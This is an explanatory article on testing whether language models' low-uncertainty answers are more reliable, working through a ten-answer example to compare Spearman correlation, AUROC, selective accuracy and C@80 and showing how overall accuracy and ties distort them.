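# Rank correlation and selective accuracy: testing whether an AI system's low-uncertainty answers are more reliable

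## What does it mean to test whether low-uncertainty answers are more reliable?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Researchers therefore try to give each answer an uncertainty score, a number that is higher when the system is less sure. Confidence is the opposite of uncertainty, so on a scale from 0 to 1, an uncertainty of 0.2 is a confidence of 0.8. The scores are useful if answers with low uncertainty are right more often than answers with high uncertainty. To test this, researchers mark a batch of answers right or wrong and compare the marks with the scores.

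Someone who has an answer and a confidence score must decide whether to trust the answer, check it, or do without it. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest program for this, which returns the answer if its confidence meets a fixed threshold and otherwise outputs "I do not know". *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a third option, which is to send a doubtful answer to a verifier or to a slower, more compute-intensive round of reasoning.

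Augenstein (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found that people check some chatbot answers and accept others without checking. The study combined interviews, a survey of 1,000 people and an experiment with 5,151. Confidence indicators changed how much people initially trusted an answer, though they disagreed about what "confidence" meant.

Checking answers takes time or money, so a good uncertainty score helps people check the ones most likely to be wrong. If the scores are unrelated to correctness, checking only the high-uncertainty answers catches no more errors on average than checking the same number at random, and people may trust the rest more than the evidence justifies.

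### Where the scores come from

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, sort methods for estimating uncertainty into five kinds: token probabilities, stated numbers, hedging words, agreement among repeated samples, and internal states.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every token it might write next. Tao and colleagues calculate an uncertainty score by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, turning the average back into a probability and subtracting it from one. If an answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the square root of 0.9 × 0.4 is 0.6, so the uncertainty is 0.4. Multiplying the probabilities without averaging would make answers look more uncertain as they get longer, since ten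 tokens at 0.9 each multiply to about 0.35.

Averaging doesn't correct for differences in wording. "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer, yet the model divides its probability between them. Token probabilities therefore mix doubt about phrasing with doubt about meaning, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out. Some companies also withhold these probabilities. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quoted an error message to the effect that reasoning models do not support them, although GPT-5.1 still returned some. A user on Google's forum reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, while the older 2.5 Flash did return them.

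Asking the model to state its confidence avoids the problem of access. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes early work from 2022, in which Stephanie Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to add a probability to each answer. Current models need only a prompt. *VIALS* (2026), a benchmark of visual tasks from the life sciences, asks the model to rate its confidence from 1 ("essentially guessing") to 5. Other researchers ask for a percentage, or show the model its own answer in a second call and ask how likely it is to be true.

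The confidence a model reports depends on how one asks for it. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) took answers to 99 trivia questions from each of two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash, kept the answers fixed, and reworded the request for confidence. The rewording moved the confidence for between 4% and 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8, so a program using that threshold would have treated those answers differently.

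Uncertainty scores can also come from hedges such as "probably" and "might". A second model reads the answer and converts the hedging into a number; Tao and colleagues used Llama 4 Maverick for this. Very small models often failed to follow the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty, and the second model tended to give such responses high uncertainty scores. Many of these responses were wrong, so the scores separated right answers from wrong ones quite well, even though this had little to do with hedging.

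Agreement scores require several answers to the same question, generated with some randomness. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence as the share of samples that give the most common answer. If seven of ten samples agree, the confidence is 0.7 and the uncertainty is 0.3. This works for multiple-choice letters and numbers, but free-form answers seldom match word for word. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups the samples by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other, and then measures how widely the samples are spread across the groups.

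Deciding whether two answers have the same meaning is difficult. Shi, Zhang and Ye (2026), in *SAGE*, note that a general measure of text similarity can rate 52, 53 and 54 as close, although at most one of them is the right answer to a sum. Each extra sample also requires another run of the model, and the samples can all repeat the same mistake. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers to each question, and all three matched the original answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. These counts are small, but all six wrong answers received the highest possible agreement score.

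Internal-state scores use the numbers a network computes while producing its output. In a survey of 159 papers, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) found that most of these methods train a separate model on the internal states, typically to predict whether the answer is right. This requires access to the model's internal states, which companies with closed models do not provide, and usually a set of answers already known to be right or wrong. A fair test must then use questions that were not in the training data.

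### What counts as right

Nobody can look up the true uncertainty of an answer, so Liang and colleagues conclude that a test must compare uncertainty scores with something whose value is known. Most researchers use correctness (146 of the 159 papers). A few use other things, such as whether the answer follows from a document the user supplied.

A correctness label is the score an answer gets when checked against a reference, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For multiple-choice questions, a program can assign the label by comparing two letters. For free text, researchers have to choose a rule. They may require an exact match with the reference, count overlapping words, or ask another language model or people to judge the answer. These rules sometimes disagree. Meyer and colleagues found that exact matching had marked an answer wrong because of the difference between "Hazell" and "James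 Hazell". Long answers often mix true and false claims, so their labels can be grades between 0 and 1, such as the share of claims that a reliable source supports.

The grader should not take the score into account. The VIALS benchmark removes the line with the stated confidence before grading the answer, so that a confident tone in that line cannot affect the grade.

Low uncertainty does not guarantee a right answer under any of the five methods. Shi and colleagues, whose score measures how much a model's repeated answers vary, state that a model may be stable and wrong, or unstable and occasionally right. Whether low scores go with right answers has to be tested, and the result for one model, kind of score and set of questions may not hold for others.

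### Ten answers

In this invented example, a system has answered ten questions. The table lists its answers from least to most uncertain.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Label | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

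Six of the ten answers are right, so the full-coverage accuracy, with no answer set aside, is 60%. Uncertainty orders the answers well, since the three least uncertain are all right and the two most uncertain are both wrong. The average uncertainty is about 0.27 for right answers and 0.55 for wrong ones.

It is not perfect, though, because no uncertainty cut-off separates all the right answers from all the wrong ones. Answer 4 is wrong but has lower uncertainty than three right answers (5, 6 and 8). Answer 7 is also wrong and comes just ahead of answer 8, which is right.

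### Order and values

These scores can be tested on their order and on their values. Del and colleagues call a score "discriminative" if right answers tend to have lower uncertainty than wrong ones, and "calibrated" if its values match how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right.

The ten answers show how much calibration and ranking can differ. Halving every uncertainty score gives scores from 0.025 to 0.40 and keeps the answers in the same order. But the average confidence is now 0.81, while only 60% of the answers are right. Replacing every score with 0.40 instead gives each answer a confidence of 0.60, which matches the share that are right. The scores are then perfectly calibrated, but they can't help anyone decide which answers to check because they are all the same.

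Researchers have separate measures for order and for values, and one common measure that responds to both.

| Measure | What it reports | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | How closely the ranking by uncertainty follows the correctness labels | Order |
| Selective accuracy (acc@80, acc@60, acc@50) | Accuracy on the 80, 60 or 50 percent of answers with the lowest uncertainty | Order |
| AUROC | The probability that a random right answer has lower uncertainty than a random wrong one, ties counting half | Order |
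| AURC | The area under a curve of the error rate among kept answers against the share of answers kept | Order |
| AUGRC | The area under a similar curve that counts accepted errors as a share of all answers | Order |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | The average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of similar confidence | Values |
| Brier score | The mean squared difference between confidence and the 0 or 1 label | Both |

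All the measures of order except AUROC also depend on how many answers are right. The Brier score depends on both the order and the values of the confidences because, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains, it rewards each confidence for being close to its answer's label.

Real systems come close to both altered versions of the ten answers. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) examined 23,391 candidate answers from language models that deliberate in groups. The answers' average stated confidence was 0.79, but only 52% were right, so the confidence values were badly inflated. The AUROC was 0.72, where random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1, so ranking the answers by confidence still gave a fair amount of information about which were right.

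*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) reports the opposite case in a slightly different task, detecting conflicts between facts of different dates in a model's memory. The detectors' calibration error was very low, below 0.02, but their AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, so the worst did no better than chance. Such conflicts were rare, and a detector can be well calibrated on a rare event by giving every case roughly the same low probability.

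Which test matters more depends on the use. A program that picks the 20 most doubtful answers out of 100 for a person to check needs only the order, while someone who reads "90% confident" and acts on it relies on the value. Shi and colleagues prioritise order because they say it bears directly on "trusting, verifying, or abstaining". Del and colleagues also measure order alone, for a more practical reason. Models' stated confidence is often on the wrong scale, and an agreement score can take only a few values when there are few samples. A measure of values would penalise both scores for these problems even where they sorted the answers well.

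In the survey by Liang and colleagues, 146 papers test scores against correctness, and 81 of those report only measures of ranking. Liang and colleagues also warn that papers often present ranking results as calibration, so a reader has to check which measure was computed before concluding anything about the scores' values.

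## What does the Spearman correlation between uncertainty and correctness measure?

The Spearman correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It runs from −1, when one ordering is the exact reverse of the other, to 1, when they are identical. To test an uncertainty score, researchers rank the answers by uncertainty and by correctness, then correlate the two rankings. Right answers should have lower uncertainty than wrong ones, so a useful score gives a negative correlation.

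The Spearman correlation uses ranks, so a rise of 0.1 in uncertainty doesn't have to mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) use only rank measures for this reason in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. Halving every score, as in the earlier example, leaves the Spearman correlation unchanged.

### Computing it on the ten answers

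The calculation first ranks the answers by uncertainty, with 1 for the lowest, and then ranks the labels from wrong to right. Labels have only two values, so answers tie, and each tied answer gets the average of the ranks the tied group occupies. The four wrong answers occupy ranks 1 to 4, so each gets 2.5, and the six right answers occupy ranks 5 to 10, so each gets 7.5.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
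|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Label rank | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Spearman correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between these two rows of ranks. Both rows average 5.5. For each answer, we subtract 5.5 from both ranks and multiply the results, so answer 1 gives (1 − 5.5) × (7.5 − 5.5) = −9. The ten products add up to −40. The squared differences add up to 82.5 for the uncertainty ranks and 60 for the label ranks, so the correlation is −40 / √(82.5 × 60) ≈ −0.57.

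When answers are labeled only right or wrong, the Spearman correlation is the difference between the average uncertainty ranks of the right and wrong answers, rescaled. Here the average rank is 4.17 for the right answers and 7.5 for the wrong ones. If the two averages were equal, the correlation would be zero.

Many textbooks and papers print a shorter formula, 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an answer's two ranks and n is the number of answers. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a study of four models that are now old, is one example. The short formula is exact only when there are no ties, and right-or-wrong labels have many. Confidence ranks the ten answers in the reverse order of uncertainty, so the two correlations should differ only in sign, but the short formula gives −0.35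 for uncertainty and 0.62 for confidence.

### The sign

Papers differ on whether a good score should have a positive or a negative correlation. Correlating uncertainty with correctness gives −0.57 on the ten answers. Correlating confidence with correctness, or uncertainty with *in*correctness as Ielanskyi and colleagues do, gives +0.57. Shi and colleagues refer to uncertainty throughout but report the coefficient so that higher is better, which means they have flipped the sign. A negative entry in such a table means that the wrong answers tended to have lower uncertainty. The rest of this section omits the sign unless it matters.

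### The link to AUROC

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) equals the share of pairs, each made up of one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer has the lower uncertainty. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Three right answers have lower uncertainty than answer 4, five have lower uncertainty than answer 7, and all six have lower uncertainty than answers 9 and 10. The right answer therefore has the lower uncertainty in 3 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83.

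If no two answers have the same uncertainty, the Spearman correlation follows from the AUROC and the accuracy. Suppose there are R right and W wrong answers, n in all. A wrong answer's uncertainty rank depends on how many other wrong answers and how many right answers come before it. Averaged over the wrong answers, the rank is (W + 1)/2 + R × AUROC. The average rank of the right answers is (R + 1)/2 + W × (1 − AUROC), by the same reasoning. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

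gap between the average ranks = n × (AUROC − ½).

For the ten answers this is 10 × 0.333 = 3.33, which matches 7.5 − 4.17.

To turn the gap into a correlation, divide it by the standard deviation of the ranks and multiply by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the full-coverage accuracy. This holds for the correlation of any quantity with a two-valued label. The ranks 1 to n have a standard deviation of about n/√12, so n cancels and

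size of the Spearman correlation ≈ √(3p(1 − p)) × (2 × AUROC − 1).

The approximation is already good for ten answers, where it gives 0.849 × 0.667 = 0.57. The first factor, 0.849, depends only on how many answers are right, and it sets a ceiling on the correlation. The second factor, 0.667, is ranking quality, which is 0 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones.

| Full-coverage accuracy | Largest possible correlation | Correlation when AUROC is 0.83 |
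|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 60% | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 95% | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Even an uncertainty score that perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones can't produce a correlation of magnitude 1, because the right answers have different uncertainty ranks but the same label. At 99% accuracy, nearly every answer has the same label, so the labels can explain very little of the variation in uncertainty. The maximum is symmetrical around 50% accuracy, so it is the same for a model that is right 10% of the time as for one that is right 90% of the time.

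The correlation falls as a model's accuracy rises above 50%, even if its uncertainty scores separate right from wrong answers equally well. If accuracy rises from 60% to 95% and AUROC stays at 0.83, the correlation falls from 0.57 to 0.25. Someone who saw only the correlations would conclude that the uncertainty scores had become much worse.

The results of Ni and colleagues include a case like this, in which ChatGPT (the 2023 model GPT-3.5 Turbo) was asked to name the parents of celebrities and, separately, to name a child of those parents. It was right on 58% of the parent questions and 13% of the child questions. The correlation between token-probability confidence and correctness was 0.58 for parents and 0.42 for children. Solving the formula for AUROC gives about 0.84 for parents and 0.86 for children, so the model's confidence sorted its answers about equally well on both sets. The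 correlation dropped because of the difference in accuracy.

### Are the two measures equivalent?

If researchers compare several uncertainty scores on the same answers with the same labels, and none of the scores has ties, the Spearman correlation and AUROC will put the scores in the same order, because the factor √(3p(1 − p)) is the same for all of them. The two measures still take different values. The ten answers, for example, have a correlation of 0.57 and an AUROC of 0.83. Ielanskyi and colleagues' remark, in an appendix, that with discretised labels the Spearman correlation is "numerically equivalent to AUROC" is therefore wrong if taken literally.

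This no longer holds when accuracy changes. Accuracy usually differs between two models answering the same questions, and between two sets of questions answered by the same model. It also depends on the grader, because fewer answers count as correct under a stricter grading rule. This matters especially for the work of Ielanskyi and colleagues, who study the effect of replacing one grading rule with another. A change in Spearman correlation after such a replacement could come from the change in accuracy alone.

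If a paper reports accuracy (p) alongside the correlation, a reader can remove the effect of accuracy by dividing the correlation by √(3p(1 − p)), which gives 2 × AUROC − 1. If this value is above 1 by more than rounding can explain, either the scores have many ties or the labels are not simply right or wrong.

### Ties among the scores

Ties are common, especially when a model states its own confidence. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B to classify film reviews as positive or negative and to give a confidence from 0 to 100. The model used only eight different values, and it gave exactly 95 for more than half of its answers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found a similar pattern in six models, including the newer GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each model,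 the three most frequent values covered at least 78% of the answers. Agreement scores computed from only a few samples also often tie.

Ties can move the two measures in opposite directions. Suppose the system rounds its uncertainties for the ten answers, reporting "low" for those below 0.5 and "high" for the rest. Answers 1 to 6 now tie, and so do answers 7 to 10. The AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.79, as expected when information is lost, but the Spearman correlation rises from 0.57 to 0.58.

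It rises because ties raise the ceiling. The right answers no longer differ so much in uncertainty rank, and there is less variation for the labels to leave unexplained. A two-valued score that matched the labels exactly would have a correlation of 1, while a perfect score without ties stops at 0.85 at this accuracy. (Some statisticians use a version of the coefficient without this adjustment for ties. *Modeling Count Data via Copulas* (2020) shows that under that version two quantities with two values each can't exceed 0.75, which is a different limit from those in the table above.)

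Spearman and AUROC can therefore rank two scores differently, even on the same answers. This appears to have happened in the data of Ni and colleagues, who also asked each model to say "certain" or "uncertain" after its answer, which gives a score with two values. For GPT-Instruct, another old OpenAI model, on the child questions, this stated certainty had a correlation of 0.44 with correctness, slightly better than the 0.41 for the token probabilities. But the model said "certain" for about 90% of its right answers and "uncertain" for about 69% of its wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. The token probabilities, which rarely tie, had an AUROC of about 0.83 by the formula, so the stated certainty had the higher correlation only because it was coarser.

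If the model's token probabilities are available, they can be used to break the ties. Merdjanovska and colleagues averaged over the digits the model might have written. If the model gives a probability of 0.7 to "9" and 0.3 to "8" as the first digit and always writes "5" as the second, the confidence becomes 10 × 8.7 + 5 = 92 instead of 95. On the film reviews, this increased the number of distinct confidence values from eight to 630. Across four sets of classification questions, the average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so most of the new distinctions did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

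The Spearman correlation is undefined if every answer has the same score, because the standard deviation of the ranks is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. The AUROC is still defined and equals 0.5, because every pair is a tie and counts as half. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) found that GPT-5-nano's stated confidence had only one usable level on each of three sets of questions, while the eight other models had between 2 and 13.

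Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, obtained this result for a score that scales the probabilities of all the sampled answers to total 1 and then adds them up. The sum is always 1 unless the unlikely answers are discarded first, and its AUROC was 50.0%. When a score is constant, software usually returns "not a number" for the Spearman correlation. If a researcher then averages over several datasets and skips the missing values, the average leaves out the datasets where the score was useless.

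### Correlating averages instead of answers

Some papers sort the answers into groups, average the confidence and the correctness within each group, and correlate the averages. Ni and colleagues reported both kinds of correlation. For the binned kind, they put the answers in order of token-probability confidence, divided them into ten equal bins and correlated the ten pairs of averages. These are their results for token probabilities on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google:

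| Model | Single answers | Ten bins |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Mistral | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| GPT-Instruct | 0.34 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 0.35 | 1 |

The models had not become better at recognising their mistakes. Averaging removes the variation among answers within each bin, which makes it hard to tell whether a particular answer is right. Only the trend from bin to bin remains, and a rank correlation ignores how steep that trend is. Suppose a model gives thousands of answers, and accuracy rises by one percentage point per bin, from 30% in the least confident tenth to 39% in the most confident. The binned correlation is a perfect 1. If confidence is unrelated to correctness within each bin, the correlation over single answers is 0.06 and the AUROC is 0.54, barely better than chance.

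The correlation also depends on the number of bins. If the ten answers are split into two halves, 80% of the less uncertain half and 40% of the more uncertain half are right, so the correlation between uncertainty and accuracy is −1. With five bins of two answers each, it is −0.74. Ni and colleagues concluded that the models' confidence follows the overall trend but is much less informative in detail. Anyone who has to decide about one answer at a time needs the correlation over single answers.

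Averages over whole datasets raise the same problem. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied hedging phrases such as "I think" in 13 models. For each phrase, they correlated the model's average confidence on each dataset, measured by agreement among samples, with its accuracy on that dataset. In their main results, which use Pearson correlation, the average over phrases ranged from 0.07 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.70 for the small model Qwen3-0.6B. Liu and Cohan take a high value to mean that confidence follows the dataset's difficulty. The value could be high even if confidence were unrelated to which answers within a dataset were right.

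They also average correlations with Fisher's method instead of the plain mean. It stretches the scale near −1 and 1, takes the mean there and converts it back, so 0.2 and 0.8 average to 0.57 instead of 0.5. This doesn't help with the accuracy problem, because Spearman correlations from an easy dataset and a hard one still have different ceilings.

### Kendall's tau and Pearson's r

Kendall's tau and Pearson's r are often reported alongside Spearman's correlation. Kendall's tau counts pairs, like the AUROC. The ten answers make 45 pairs, of which 20 are in the expected order, 4 are in the wrong order and 21 have two equal labels. The simplest version divides 20 − 4 by 45 and gives 0.36, while tau-b, which adjusts for ties, gives 0.49. Tau-b also depends on accuracy. Without ties among the scores, it is about √(2p(1 − p)) × (2 × AUROC − 1), or 0.82 times the Spearman correlation, so it adds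 little for right-or-wrong labels. The published figures of Ni and colleagues fit this ratio closely (0.58 and 0.47 for ChatGPT on the parent questions, for example), which suggests that they computed both coefficients with the adjustment for ties rather than with the short formulas they printed. Pearson's r uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks. On the ten answers it is −0.56, close to Spearman's −0.57. But some uncertainty scores have no upper limit, and if the last score were 8 instead of 0.80, Pearson's r would weaken to −0.44 even though the order of the answers had not changed. Pearson's r therefore depends on the spacing of the scores as well as their ranking and, like the other two coefficients, on how many answers are right.

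### Graded labels

For right-or-wrong labels, the AUROC is usually the better choice because it measures ranking quality without the effect of accuracy. Spearman is more useful when answers can be partly right, as with most summaries and translations. Huang, Song and colleagues (2023) included both tasks in *Look Before You Leap*, where they examined how twelve uncertainty measures correlate with the quality of a model's output.

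The AUROC needs two classes, so a researcher must choose a cut-off to use it on grades. A cut-off of 0.5 would turn 0.49 into "wrong" and 0.51 into "right", and would treat 0.51 and 1 as equally good. A different cut-off could give a different AUROC. The Spearman correlation uses the order of all the grades and needs no cut-off.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it this way in *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*. They studied questions that come with a passage containing the answer, and graded each answer by F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words it shares with the reference. Their uncertainty score was the entropy of the model's probabilities for the answer's first token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Across six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, the correlation between entropy and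 F1 ranged from −0.22 to −0.53. They kept the negative sign, so values further from zero are better. Giving the model the passage strengthened the correlation for five of the six, most of all for Llama 2 13B, from −0.30 to −0.51. The correlation hardly changed for Mistral 7B.

Grades also raise the ceiling, but less so when many answers share the same grade. If the uncertainty scores have no ties, the ceiling is √(1 − Σpᵢ³), where pᵢ is the share of answers with grade i. With two grades, this is again √(3p(1 − p)). If 40% of the answers get 0, another 40% get 1 and the rest all get different grades, the ceiling is about 0.93. F1 scores for short answers tend to cluster at 0 and 1, so even with graded labels, a comparison between two models can partly reflect how often each gets full marks.

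The grades also have to rank answers by how correct they are. In the earlier example, "Hazell" would get an F1 of only 0.67 against "James Hazell". A confident model would then have low uncertainty on an answer with a middling grade, which would weaken the correlation and make the uncertainty score look worse.

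## What does accuracy on the most confident 80, 60 or 50 percent measure?

To compute selective accuracy, researchers sort the answers by uncertainty, keep a chosen percentage with the lowest uncertainty, and calculate the share of those answers that are correct. The percentage kept is the coverage, so acc@80 is the accuracy at 80% coverage. Some papers instead report the selective risk, which is the error rate among the kept answers and equals one minus the selective accuracy.

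The ten answers from the first section give these results:

| Coverage | Answers kept | Right answers kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 to 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 80% | 1 to 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 60% | 1 to 6 | 5 | 83% |
| 50% | 1 to 5 | 4 | 80% |

A selective accuracy is easier to interpret than a Spearman correlation. An acc@80 of 75% means that after the most uncertain 20% of these answers are set aside, 75% of the rest are correct. But it uses much less of the ranking, because it depends only on which answers are kept, not on their order. Reordering answers 1 to 8 would leave acc@80 unchanged. Even a perfect ranking would have an acc@80 of 75%, since both of the answers set aside are already wrong.

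### Accuracy can fall as coverage falls

Going from 60% to 50% coverage lowers the accuracy from 83% to 80% because it removes answer 6, which is right. Removing a wrong answer raises the accuracy of the rest, and removing a right one lowers it unless all the others are right too. If the ten answers are removed one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, the accuracy goes from 60% to 67, 75, 71, 83, 80 and 75%, and then to 100% when three or fewer remain. A researcher who chose the coverage after seeing these numbers could pick one that makes the system look good.

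In a large test, where a single answer hardly affects accuracy, accuracy rises as coverage falls if the answers dropped are right less often than those kept. But accuracy can also fall over a wide range of coverages. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tested six language models on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered with yes, no or maybe from a paper's abstract. With the small model Flan-T5, accuracy was 56.0% on all answers, 54.9% on the most confident 90% and 53.7% on the most confident 80%. All six models were less accurate at 80% coverage than at full coverage.

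Their confidence score may be part of the reason. The language model breaks each question into conditions, and a separate model rates how strongly the abstract supports or contradicts each one. The confidence score is the largest gap between the support and contradiction ratings on any critical condition, so one clear-cut condition is enough for high confidence even if the evidence on the others is thin. Abdaljalil and colleagues write that risk consistently declines as coverage decreases, but in their PubMedQA results it does not consistently decline between 100% and 80% coverage. Each model's error rate averaged over all coverages was below its error rate on all answers, so the decline must come at lower coverages.

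### Three numbers with similar names

Researchers can fix the coverage, the stated confidence or the accuracy, and the resulting numbers are easy to confuse.

| Quantity | What the researcher fixes | What the number reports | On the ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| acc@50 | Coverage of 50% | Accuracy | 80% |
| Accuracy at a confidence of 0.5 or more | Lowest confidence accepted | Accuracy, at whatever coverage results | 71%, at 70% coverage |
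| C@80 | Accuracy of at least 80% | Largest coverage that achieves it | 60% |

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) measured accuracy at a fixed coverage. Its benchmark, HELM, compared 30 models that are now old. Separately from calibration, it reported accuracy on the 10% of examples to which a model gave the highest probability (acc@10), and the average accuracy over all coverages. A coverage of 10% tests only the top of the ranking. With the ten answers, it would keep only answer 1, and the accuracy would be 100%.

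Accuracy above a fixed confidence threshold depends on the values of the scores as well as their order. The ten answers have confidences from 0.95 down to 0.20, and a threshold of 0.5 accepts seven of them. Five of those seven are right, which gives an accuracy of 71%, compared with an acc@50 of 80%. If the system halves all its uncertainties, every confidence is at least 0.6, so the threshold accepts all ten answers and the accuracy drops to 60%. The acc@50 stays at 80% because the order of the answers doesn't change.

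The two measures can also give the same value by coincidence. Accuracy on answers with a confidence of 0.8 or more is 75%, and so is acc@80, but the first is calculated from four answers and the second from eight.

A confidence rule must also cover answers exactly at the threshold. Abdaljalil and colleagues accept them, while Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, accept only answers above the threshold. Answer 7, which is wrong, has a confidence of exactly 0.5, so at that threshold accuracy is 71% under the first rule and 83% under the second.

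Two models can have different coverages at the same confidence threshold. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) asked language models to judge which of two chatbot responses was better, and counted a judgment as right if it matched a human's preference. One baseline accepted every judgment with a confidence above 0.9. On the benchmark MT-Bench, it kept 91% of Qwen2.5-7B's judgments, and 75% of those were right. It kept 81% of Llama-3.1-70B's judgments, and 82% of those were right. Part of Llama's advantage came from leaving out more of its judgments. Both models' accuracy on the accepted judgments was also well below 0.9.

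Cole and colleagues fixed the accuracy. Their C@80 is the largest coverage at which at least 80% of the kept answers are right. For the ten answers, C@80 is 60%, because accuracy is 83% at that coverage and below 80% at every higher one. The search has to start from full coverage, because a program that started with the most confident answer and stopped the first time accuracy fell below 80% would stop at answer 4 and report 30%.

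C@80 depends strongly on the model's overall accuracy. If 60% of all answers are right, the kept set can't exceed 60/0.8 = 75% of the answers, because there aren't enough right answers to make up 80% of anything larger. Cole and colleagues tested Google's older model PaLM on two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions (without the ambiguous ones) and TriviaQA. Their scores included repetition, the share of sampled answers that match the model's main answer, and self-verification, the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. The table adds the highest C@80 that each accuracy allows.

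| Questions | Full-coverage accuracy | Highest possible C@80 | C@80, repetition | C@80, self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 51.7% | 64.6% | 45.4% | 9.0% |
| TriviaQA | 72.5% | 90.6% | 88.1% | 81.8% |

The AUROC of self-verification was similar on the two sets, 0.71 and 0.74, but its C@80 was 9% on Natural Questions and 82% on TriviaQA. Before any answers were set aside, the model's accuracy was 28 points below the target on Natural Questions but only 7.5 points below it on TriviaQA, where setting aside a modest number of wrong answers was enough to reach it.

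### What full-coverage accuracy allows

Full-coverage accuracy limits acc@c in the same way. Let A be the share of all answers that are right and c the coverage, both as fractions. At best, the system keeps as many right answers as possible, so acc@c can't be higher than A/c, or 1 if A/c is more than 1. At worst, it sets aside as many right answers as possible. It sets aside only 1 − c of all answers, so acc@c can't be lower than (A − (1 − c))/c, or 0 if that is negative.

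| Full-coverage accuracy | Range of acc@80 | Range of acc@50 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12.5% to 37.5% | 0% to 60% |
| 60% | 50% to 75% | 20% to 100% |
| 80% | 75% to 100% | 60% to 100% |
| 95% | 93.75% to 100% | 90% to 100% |

The possible range of acc@80 depends on the model's overall accuracy, A. A model that is right 95% of the time would get about 94% even with the worst possible uncertainty score, while a model that is right 30% of the time can't get above 37.5% even with a perfect one. At HELM's coverage of 10%, any model with an accuracy between 10% and 90% could get anything from 0 to 100%, so these limits hardly matter. Readers still need to know A to interpret the result, because a random score gives an acc@c of A on average at any coverage.

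A selective accuracy therefore means little without the full-coverage accuracy beside it. The difference between them, acc@c − A, is the gain from setting answers aside. To see how large the gain is compared with what was possible, divide it by the largest gain that A and c allow:

share of the possible gain = (acc@c − A) / (min(1, A/c) − A).

The share is 1 for a score that does as well as possible at that coverage, 0 on average for a random score, and negative for one that sets aside too many right answers. It is undefined if all the answers are right, since no gain is then possible. For the ten answers:

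| Coverage | Accuracy | Gain (points) | Largest possible gain (points) | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 15 | 15 | 100% |
| 60% | 83% | 23 | 40 | 58% |
| 50% | 80% | 20 | 40 | 50% |

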